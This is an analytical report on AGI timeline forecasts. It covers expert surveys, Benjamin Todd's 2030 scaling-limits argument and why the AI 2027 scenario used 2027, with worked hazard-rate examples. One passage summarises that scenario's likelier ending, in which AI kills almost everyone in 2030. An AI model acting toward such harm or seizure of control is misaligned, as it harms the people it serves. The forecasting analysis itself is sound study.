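Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047, so the evidence about its accuracy is indirect. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined decades of predictions about human-level AI. They found that more than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years from the time of writing, and that experts did no better than non-experts. In Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University similarly says that expert polls on AI "don't have a good track record".

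Researchers more likely changed their minds because of new systems than because they prefer dates about 20 years ahead. AI Impacts' latest dates do fit that old pattern suspiciously well, since 2047 was 24 years away when researchers answered and 2042 was 18. But the 2016 survey produced 2061, which was 45 years away, and the 2022 survey produced a date 38 years away.

Unlike the early enthusiasts, the panels have recently erred mostly by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, the average expert, superforecaster and member of the public all expected the best model to score well under 23% by the end of 2026. The best model reached 53% a year before that date. Superforecasters expected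 OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the solution, and doing so could take years, but Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

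The institute's spring 2026 panel made the same error in a shorter-term forecast. It forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The experts' median date for a horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December would mean doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 to eight by the middle of 2030 would mean doubling only about every three years. Together, the medians imply that progress would slow to about a fifth of its pace almost immediately. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies a milder slowdown. Some slowdown is possible, but if a panel always predicts one, its dates will keep being too late until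 one happens.

The superforecasters' views have changed more than the experts'. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average forecast for AI's importance in 2040 rose about twice as much as the experts', and in 2026 the superforecasters gave an earlier date for AGI than the experts did.

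### What the misses say about AGI

The record doesn't support moving every survey date earlier by a fixed amount. A 28-year error in the maths forecast doesn't imply the same error in the HLMI forecast, because many proofs and programs are as easy for a computer to check as the games of Go in Sanders's argument, while HLMI requires every task, including physical ones. Forecasters were also broadly right that AI would have had little effect on GDP or employment by now, and those forecasts are closer to full automation of labour than a coding test is.

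How far someone should revise their forecast depends on how closely they think test scores and AGI are connected. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a fast view, on which AGI has an 80% chance by 2050, and a slow view, on which it has a 20% chance, for a combined chance of 50%. If the recent scores were four times as likely on the fast view, its weight rises to 80% and the chance of AGI by 2050 rises to 68%. If the scores were equally likely on both views, because the slow view already included systems that excel at tests but can't do most jobs, the chance stays at 50%.

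Counting each miss separately would also be a mistake. Three independent results of this strength would raise the chance to 79%, but the scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks come from much the same improvement in AI models. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement was bound to be wrong on all three.

One could instead extrapolate the revisions. AI Impacts' median date has moved earlier in every round, from 2061 to 2042 over eight years. Well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should make it now. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* applies this reasoning to individual forecasters, treating their past changes as a reason to update straight away.

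Over a longer period, survey dates have not moved steadily in one direction. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from an earlier survey of experts, about the same as the newest dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that re-questioned people from the 2016 sample. Their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, and anyone extrapolating from that change would have expected the next date to be later still.

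## 2030: a date set by the limits of scaling

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, has reviewed the surveys and forecasting panels, but rather than rely on them he prefers to work out what is driving AI progress and how long it can continue. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, March 2025, updated October 2026), he argues that investment and research effort can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so either AI becomes good enough by about then to keep its own progress going, or progress slows.

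Todd expects the yearly chance of AGI to start falling around 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. The date is neither his median nor his mode. His milestone has also become harder. In 2025 he meant roughly AI that matches people at most knowledge work, and in 2026 he means AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.

### Four drivers until 2028

Todd's 2025 argument begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Each year, developers were using over four times as much computing power for training as the year before, and better algorithms were making each unit of it three times as effective. Together, these increased "effective" computing power 12-fold a year. Todd calculated that by about 2028 a developer could train a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective computing power, as big a jump as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

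His next driver is reinforcement learning. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, then adjust it to favor the kind of reasoning that succeeded. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 did barely better than guessing in 2023. OpenAI's o1, which had this kind of training, scored 70% in late 2024, about as well as people with PhDs in the subject. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on computing power for this stage of training its R1 model, so Todd thought larger companies could spend a thousand times more.

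Developers can also let a model think for longer before it answers, which uses more "test-time compute". Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute and o1 for the equivalent of an hour. Finally, agent scaffolding gives a model memory and tools so it can carry out long tasks. Small gains in reliability make an agent much more likely to complete these tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, and at 99% the chance is 82%.

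Todd expected all four drivers to last until 2028 and perhaps until 2032. He also expected researchers to find at least one more, because they had found a new one every year or two. In October 2026 all four were still working, although pretraining had grown more slowly than before. However, 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now takes up most training computation. Its share was tiny in 2024, so it could grow much faster than total training computation, but from now on it can grow only about as fast as the total.

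Todd gets from these drivers to AGI by extrapolating two trends. The first is the length of software tasks that the best models can do with 80% reliability, which was three hours in September 2026. If it keeps growing at its pace since 2024, it will reach about a month in 2028 and several years in 2029 or 2030. The second trend is revenue, which gives a similar date. Frontier AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year, and if that keeps tripling each year, it will reach $10 trillion around the end of 2030. Todd thinks AI that earned that much would be close to AGI, meaning AI that can do most remote work.

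### What becomes scarce

In 2025 money looked like a serious obstacle. Companies with annual profits of $50–100 billion could afford a $10 billion training run, but one ten times larger would cost hundreds of billions, on the scale of the Apollo programme. AI revenue has since grown about tenfold. Todd now estimates that developers can afford a model with 100 times GPT-4's computing power in 2028, and that another factor of 100 would take trillions of dollars. He thinks AI revenue could reach trillions within one to three years on current trends, which might make even that affordable. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* puts total investment in AI by the end of the decade above $10 trillion and discusses whether the borrowing involved could cause a sovereign debt crisis.

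Todd now worries more about chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and in early 2025 it still used most of its leading-edge capacity for mobile phones. It could comfortably have made five times as many AI chips, but fifty times as many would have been very hard. By October 2026 AI chips already took up about half of that capacity. One more doubling would use up the rest, and growth would then depend on how fast TSMC can build new factories.

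Spending on AI chips was doubling every year when Todd first wrote. If the number of chips also doubles every year, the remaining capacity covers about one year of growth. After that, if TSMC's total output keeps growing at its recent rate of 10% a year and chips become 1.6 times as efficient each year, the computing power added each year would be about 1.8 times the amount added the year before. The world's total computing power for AI was tripling yearly in October 2026. TSMC could probably build factories faster than it has so far, so 1.8 is pessimistic.

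Electricity is another limit. In 2025 Todd estimated that AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40% or more. The supply of researchers is also limited. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. Todd thought the supply of talent would last until the end of the decade.

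If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improved by 50% a year instead of tripling, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about seven years instead of about 2.5. Todd originally said more than 14 years, which is about right only if the combined improvement is 50% a year.

### A high yearly chance, then a low one

Todd argues that researchers are most likely to build AGI while the resources they work with are growing fastest. He therefore thinks the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, is high now and will be lower in the 2030s. He rejects the common assumption that if nobody knows when AGI will arrive, it is about as likely in one five-year period as in the next.

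In a hypothetical case, two forecasters at the start of 2027 both give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year through 2030, if it hasn't arrived already. After 2030, one lowers the yearly chance to 3% because inputs have slowed, and the other keeps it at 10%.

| | 10% through 2030, then 3% | 10% throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 34% | 34% |
| Chance by the end of 2035 | 44% | 61% |
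| Chance by the end of 2050 | 64% | 92% |
| Median | late 2039 | mid-2033 |
| 90% chance | 2092 | late 2048 |

The two forecasters agree completely about this decade, but their median dates for AGI are six years apart, and the dates by which they give it a 90% chance are more than forty years apart. If 2030 ends without AGI, the first forecaster's median moves from 2039 to 2053, while the second's moves from 2033 to 2037.

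The median also depends on how suddenly the yearly chance drops. If the first forecaster instead lowered it by one percentage point a year, from 9% in 2031 to 3% in 2037, the median would be 2034. Todd expects progress to slow gradually. Cotra's 2022 forecast contained a similar drop after 2040, for much the same reason, and a commenter raised a similar objection.

In October 2026 Todd put the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. If the yearly chance after 2030 were 3%, his forecast would require at least a 42% chance by the end of 2030, or about 13% a year from the start of 2027. In March 2025 he had given roughly even odds of AI with transformative effects by around 2030, though he said his number could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day. He mainly meant AI that could contribute meaningfully to AI research. He thought AI that does almost all remote work more cheaply than people might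 well take longer.

### "This decade or bust"

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the same argument more bluntly in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, writing that it was "either this decade or bust". By "bust" he meant only a lower probability per year. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already used the phrase in a section heading of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A set of Rose-Hulman course slides, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), follows the essay heading by heading.

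Patel reasoned that training computation was growing more than fourfold a year and would run into limits on chips, power and even its share of GDP by 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have made the easiest improvements. He concluded that the yearly probability of AGI "craters". He also called AGI timelines "very lognormal", but the lognormal shape explains less of the drop than he suggests. In the lognormal example at the start of this report, the hazard rate falls only from about 8% to 5% over more than twenty years, so a sharper drop has to come from the limits on inputs.

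His own dates were later than his slogan suggests. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He compared current models to a saxophone student who has to leave after the first mistake. The teacher then writes instructions for the next student, but no set of instructions would produce a good player. In the later essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was still "moderately bearish in the short term" and "explosively bullish in the long term".

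Patel's 2032 date doesn't fit well with a collapse in the yearly chance after 2030. At 3% a year from 2031, reaching 50% by the end of 2032 would require a 47% chance by the end of 2030, which is high for a problem that Patel saw no obvious way to solve within a few years. But learning on the job may depend more on a new idea than on larger training runs, and if so, its yearly chance needn't fall much when growth in computing power slows. His forecast for the years after 2032 does fit a collapse. Bankless' *The Scaling Era of AI is Here* reports that he gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040. If that is the same milestone, the chance after 2032 averages only 2.8% a year.

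Toby Ord expects a slowdown sooner. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argued that reinforcement learning improves models mostly by letting them make good use of longer reasoning, so developers have to spend more every time a model answers. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), he saw room to increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. He therefore predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He guessed that scaling would matter perhaps half as much as before, but acknowledged that someone might find something new to scale.

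Ord gave no yearly probabilities. If the chance of AGI were 10% in 2027 and 5% in every later year, the chance by the end of 2030 would be 23% and the median year would be 2039. The first example had the same median year but a 34% chance by 2030, so a forecaster who gave only the median year would hide the disagreement about this decade.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* suggests that the high cost of reasoning matters much less if a $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. Mathematics now provides some support for this. The AI systems behind OpenAI's claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem apparently did the equivalent of about a thousand years of thinking, according to 80,000 Hours.

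### Could the yearly chance stay high?

Several expected limits have already failed to stop progress. A shortage of text once threatened pretraining, but models can now generate solutions to maths problems, and developers can train the next model on the correct ones. Revenue has made funding a less urgent problem. The same could happen with chips, but a chip factory takes about two years to build, so factories that are to supply chips in 2029 need to be under construction by about 2027. Todd's overall date also hasn't moved later. In 2025 he expected growth in computing power to slow between 2028 and 2032, and in October 2026 he still expected bottlenecks around 2030.

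Better algorithms could keep AI improving even if computing power grows slowly. To estimate the effect, suppose that the yearly chance of AGI is proportional to that year's growth in effective computing power, measured in orders of magnitude, and that the 12-fold growth in Todd's article corresponds to a 10% chance.

| From 2031 | Yearly growth in effective computing power | Yearly chance of AGI | Median |
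|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 12× | 10% | 2033 |
| Computing power slows to 1.5×, efficiency still triples | 4.5× | 6.1% | 2035 |
| Both slow to 1.5× | 2.25× | 3.3% | 2039 |

On this assumption, a slowdown in hardware alone delays the median by only about two years. The 3% in the earlier example requires algorithmic progress to slow sharply as well. Todd expects it to, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Much of the case for a lower hazard rate in the 2030s depends on how closely algorithmic progress is tied to computing power, which he doesn't establish.

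AI research by AI could prevent the slowdown. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expected growth in training computation and human research labour to slow, but only if AI's contribution is left out. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's employees estimated in surveys that AI sped up their coding 1.25 times and, seven months later, four times. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that coders' productivity had only doubled, but projected a 20-fold increase by 2028 if the trend continues. Todd thinks a strong enough feedback loop could compress three to five years of progress into less than one.

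This would solve the shortage of researchers more easily than the shortage of chips, since AI researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments. But even if hardware grew slowly, they might keep algorithmic efficiency tripling, and the hazard rate would then fall much less.

### How Todd's own forecasts did

On 24 October 2026 Todd graded his predictions. He judged that about three of the benchmark extrapolations in his 2025 article were on track and three or four had been too slow. In August 2025 he had also made formal forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, including these:

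| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours | about 3 hours in September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of frontier AI companies | $225 billion | about $100 billion in October 2026 |

Todd hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030, and he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open maths problem by the end of 2027. By his count, three of his formal forecasts fell within his intervals and two missed, both because he expected much slower progress.

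Some of these grades are early. Todd considers the six-hour forecast on track, but the horizon had reached three hours in April and needs to double by December. His revenue forecast may prove too high. Even at the 5.5-fold yearly growth of 2026, revenue of $100 billion would grow to only about $153 billion by the end of the year. He says $225 billion was his median and a lower result could still fall within his interval.

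Todd attributes his errors mainly to the trend he used. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. The faster rate continued. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

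The results support his claim that the four drivers would keep working, at least up to 2026. His prediction of a slowdown after 2028 can't be tested yet. He was probably too optimistic about revenue, the only item in the table that pays for further scaling.

Neither high benchmark scores nor the survey panels' misses settle how close AGI is. Todd's own strongest case against AGI by 2030 is that AI will master well-defined tasks but stay poor at the long, messy ones that make up much of most knowledge jobs. If AI makes programmers ten times faster at coding but coding is half their job, their overall output rises about 1.8-fold.

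Evidence from workplaces gives this view some support. In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI could complete in real work at OpenAI and Google were much shorter than extrapolations from METR's tests implied. The gap at OpenAI had widened since June. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* had listed the difference between clean tests and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

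If the benchmark gains do reflect progress towards AGI, they make it more likely that AGI arrives before the limits on chips and electricity take effect, though they don't change the limits themselves. In the first example, raising the yearly chance through 2030 from 10% to 15% increases the chance of AGI by the end of that year from 34% to 48%. The median moves from 2039 to 2032, even though the yearly chances after 2030 stay the same.

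## 2027: the year chosen for the AI 2027 scenario

Todd expects progress to slow around 2030 unless AI has become good enough at AI research to keep it going. In *AI 2027*, AI reaches that point three years earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, and published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over coding early in 2027, passes human level around the middle of the year and is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task by early 2028. The scenario has two endings, and in the one the team thought more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

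### Where 2027 came from

When the team began drafting in early 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median year for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, it had been his median since December 2022.

Lifland explained the reasoning in his AXRP interview. AI already seemed very good at most things other than long-horizon agency, the ability to work through a task with many steps, notice mistakes and change approach when a plan fails. Developers had done little training aimed at this skill, and Kokotajlo thought a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark that AI seemed unlikely to master by the end of 2027. This second reason is weak, because AI could master every existing benchmark and still lack abilities that nobody had tested.

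Lifland wrote most of the first draft, although his own median in January 2024 was 2038. The team used Kokotajlo's year, 2027, because the scenario was supposed to represent his view. Lifland thought this was better than design by committee, and he considered 2027 plausible enough to work with. By publication, his median had moved earlier, to three years after Kokotajlo's.

### Why it didn't become 2028

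Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. He mainly credited an argument by Lifland and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between high benchmark scores and the ability to do real research work. He suspected he found it convincing partly because pretraining had recently slowed.

By then the team had a nearly finished draft. In comments on *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Kokotajlo recalled that they considered moving the events about a year later but decided that this would take a lot of time and wouldn't change the implications. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the scenario, adds that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and that "it would be annoying to change". The scenario therefore kept its original dates, although 2027 was no longer the median forecast, as it had been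 at the start.

The team worked in parallel on the scenario and the quantitative forecast published with it, and used the forecast mostly as a check, though many readers assumed that the date came from it. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten the story if the forecast had persuaded them that 2027 was implausible. That test was fairly easy to pass, because a model can put the most likely date much later and still leave 2027 plausible. A member of the team estimated that the timelines forecast took about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The choice of year therefore rested mainly on Kokotajlo's judgement, and an error in the model wouldn't by itself show that he was wrong.

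### The probabilities at publication

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with professional forecasters from FutureSearch to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. They defined this as AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers, using only 5% of its computing power. In the AI 2027 scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in 2027.

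| Forecaster, April 2025 | Milestone | Median | Other probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | roughly 40% by the end of 2027 |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 80% interval from 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 80% interval from 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |

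Even Kokotajlo, whose view the scenario represented, saw a roughly 60% chance that 2027 would end without AGI. Alexander wrote that he and other team members had median estimates in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *My AI Opinions*, he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

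FutureSearch's forecast is the clearest example of how a year can be among the most likely for an event and still be improbable. Schwarz, writing for the company in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, agreed that 2027 was one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder in the models. But FutureSearch's median was six years later, and its 80% interval began in 2027, so it gave only about a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by then.

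### Why a detailed story tends to run early

A detailed scenario can be too fast overall even if its writer gives every step its most likely duration. Any particular delay is usually less likely than no delay, so the obvious choice at each step is to include none. But when there are many steps, the chance that none of them is delayed can be small.

Suppose a project has five steps, and each takes 4 months with a probability of 70% or 12 months with a probability of 30%. A story that gives every step its most likely duration lasts 20 months. If the steps are independent, the chance that events go this well is $0.7^5$, or 17%. The median total is 28 months, and the mean is

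$$5\times(0.7\times4+0.3\times12)=32\text{ months}.$$

The most likely single path still takes 20 months. Each path with exactly one delay, such as a delay only at the third step, has a probability of 7%. But there are five such paths, and together they make 28 months the most likely total. Choosing the most likely duration for every step therefore gives neither the median nor the mode of the project's total duration.

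This changes if the steps share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress turns out to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each step has a 90% chance of taking 4 months, and if it is hard, each has a 50% chance. The overall chance for a single step is still 70%, but the totals are distributed differently:

| Delayed steps | Total time | Independent steps | Steps with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
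| None | 20 months | 17% | 31% |
| One | 28 months | 36% | 24% |
| Two | 36 months | 31% | 19% |
| Three | 44 months | 13% | 16% |
| Four | 52 months | 3% | 8% |
| Five | 60 months | 0.2% | 2% |

If the delays share a cause, the most likely total is the one without delays, although the median is still 28 months and the mean 32. Similarly, in April 2025, the AI 2027 team's modal year was close to 2027, but their medians were later. Lifland thinks the main steps are correlated. If AI automates coding early, that suggests it needed less computing power and fewer algorithmic advances than it might have, so AGI should also need less.

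The example leaves out steps that go faster than expected. These can't offset the delays, because a four-month step can finish at most four months early but can overrun by years. In *AI 2027*, AI progresses during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. *AI 2027* notes that this progress could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower. Going five times faster would save less than ten months, while going five times slower would add four years.

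Lifland acknowledges the difficulty, pointing out that if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the more likely outcome will never include it. Yet the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. He thinks the team probably should have included more of them, although each would have given critics another improbable detail to attack. One sympathetic reader found the scenario unrealistically smooth and listed events that could disrupt it, including tariffs on AI chips, a war over Taiwan and strict regulation. Some surprises could speed AI up, but this reader expected the worst delays to far exceed any speedup.

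This means that even a reader who finds every step of *AI 2027* convincing should expect the whole sequence to take longer. It doesn't explain how 2027 was originally chosen, because Kokotajlo's median came before the detailed steps.

### Was it a fair choice?

Lifland has argued that writers can set a scenario in the modal year if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and they are transparent about it. For Kokotajlo, the end of 2027 was at about the 40th percentile. Alexander's description puts the story at about the 20th, just within Lifland's range. FutureSearch's forecast would put it outside that range, but FutureSearch didn't write the scenario.

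This range is wide. In the lognormal example at the start of this report, it would allow any date from mid-2030 to early 2055. Lifland's rule can therefore show that a year isn't absurd, but it gives little reason to prefer that year to another. Forecasters have to rely mostly on transparency to avoid misleading readers.

The team disclosed in the first footnote on the original page that the scenario showed something like their mode and that their median for AGI was somewhat later. The footnote didn't give Kokotajlo's median of 2028, which he had posted online and mentioned in an interview with the journalist Kevin Roose. The main text called the scenario a "best guess" and gave predictive accuracy as its goal. A reader who saw this under a title containing the year could easily have missed the footnote's qualification. In November 2025 the team added a note to the introduction saying that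 they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been their modal year.

Lifland favours a concrete story because people often claim AI will take over without working out how it would happen. A detailed scenario gives readers something specific to dispute and feels more real than an abstract argument. One defender compared the choice of year to project planning, where someone may expect a project to take six months, including time for unexpected problems, but write a step-by-step plan that takes only four. The six-month estimate is more useful for scheduling, but the four-month plan is easier for a colleague to follow and criticise. This is a good reason to leave delays out of the scenario, but a weaker reason to put its completion date in the title.

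The other main defence is that a danger that might come early can deserve a warning even if it will probably come later. Karnofsky had used similar reasoning to act on a 10% chance of transformative AI, and Kokotajlo's 40% was much higher. Kokotajlo's date was also less than three years away, so waiting for more evidence would have used up much of the time available to prepare.

Critics worried about what would happen if 2027 passed quietly. One argued that with medians of 2028 and 2031, the obvious setting was 2029 or 2030. That critic thought most of the public would have found 2030 alarmingly soon too, so the warning would have lost little force and the scenario would have stayed relevant for longer. After a missed date, people might dismiss the whole subject. Another critic doubted that a warning about a small probability could work at all, because most people treat a 10% chance of disaster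 as either no chance or a certainty.

The team could have foreseen that choosing 2027 would put its credibility at risk, regardless of how much a year-end without AGI should change people's beliefs. Kokotajlo himself estimated that 2027 would more likely than not end without AGI. A later year would have reduced the risk but not removed it, since even 2030 was before Lifland's median.

One commenter who thought the team's timelines were too aggressive still told them not to worry about the title. The commenter argued that if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will care that the date was slightly wrong, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. This is persuasive for those two outcomes, but there are others in between. If AI developed much as the story describes but two years later, a 2029 title would look accurate, while the 2027 title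 would look wrong for two years.

Lifland later conceded that he could reasonably have pushed for a date between his view and Kokotajlo's. He didn't really consider it at the time, partly because Kokotajlo was leading the project. He also said that how well the idea would spread wasn't an explicit consideration. Kokotajlo had preferred the title "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". With hindsight, he thought only the last, the one title without a year, would have been better than "AI 2027".

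### How newspapers exaggerated the delay

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) reported that modelling improvements had shifted the group's median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years. Newspapers compared the new forecast with the year in the scenario's title and presented the change as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reprinted from The Guardian, contrasted the early 2030s with 2027 and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Washington Post's headline was "The world has a few more years".

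Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published a correction on 27 January 2026. They wrote that several articles had compared an old mode with a new result based on median inputs, and had implied that the team was once confident AI would reach a major milestone in 2027. Some had also attributed the new model's default dates to Kokotajlo, although the website was using Lifland's inputs, which produced later dates.

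The AGI forecasts show how much these mistakes can matter. In the table, Kokotajlo's newer mode comes from the curve he published in early 2026. A median given only as a year counts as the middle of that year.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode, then and now | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median, then and now | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
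| Lifland's median, then and now | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode with Lifland's new median | 2027 | January 2035 | about 7.5 years |

Lifland's forecast moved three and a half years later, which accounts for less than half of the apparent delay in the last comparison. Of the rest, one year is the difference between Kokotajlo's mode and his median in April 2025, and three years are the difference between his median and Lifland's at that time.

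The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, and the Irish Examiner even quoted Kokotajlo's explanation that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now "a bit longer still". The group accepted some responsibility for the confusion, acknowledging that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It also changed the model's website to show results based on Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

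## From 2027 to the 2030s and back: a model re-estimated as evidence arrives

Kokotajlo chose 2027 for the scenario mostly by judgement, but the AI Futures Project also maintains a numerical model of AI progress. Since April 2025 the group has rebuilt the model once and revised its forecasts three more times. Its dates moved into the early 2030s and then back to 2027. The group publishes many of its assumptions, so readers can check which ones changed the dates.

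The first model forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. Its successor forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, AI that a company would keep for coding even if that meant dismissing its programmers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the group's name for AI that matches the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work.

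| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2032 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
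| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | end of 2028 |
| Before November 2026 | Lifland | SAR | about 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | All the authors | SAR | 2027 |

The change in the last row is bigger than it looks, because SAR is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. In August, even Kokotajlo expected only the Automated Coder by the end of 2027.

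### METR's time horizon and the first model

METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. Systems succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which a system would succeed half the time (its 50% horizon) or 80% of the time (its 80% horizon). The choice of success rate matters a lot. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

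METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR had also noticed a possible doubling every three to five months since 2024, but from only six data points. In April 2025, OpenAI's newest models matched the faster trend, which Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* counted as support for the team's forecast. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found growth closer to tenfold a year.

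To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is enough. In the April 2025 model, Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed an 80% horizon of 1.5 months. Lifland required 10 years, partly because METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. Both started from a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled every 4.5 months. They gave about a 40% chance that the doubling time would stay constant and about a 40% chance that it would keep shrinking. They then added a few months for the AI to become cheap enough, and shortened the total because AI would speed up research along the way.

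Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". They first estimated when AI would reach a top score on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering. They then estimated how long developers would need to get from that system to a superhuman coder. The remaining gaps included handling large codebases, working without quick feedback and bringing down costs. This method deals more directly with the difference between tests and real jobs, but while forecasters can extrapolate a test score, they mostly have to guess how long each gap will take to close.

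### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model and its code. The main target was the shrinking doubling time, which made the horizon grow faster than exponentially. The model made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes $T_0$ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

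$$t=\frac{T_0}{\alpha}\left(1-(1-\alpha)^n\right).$$

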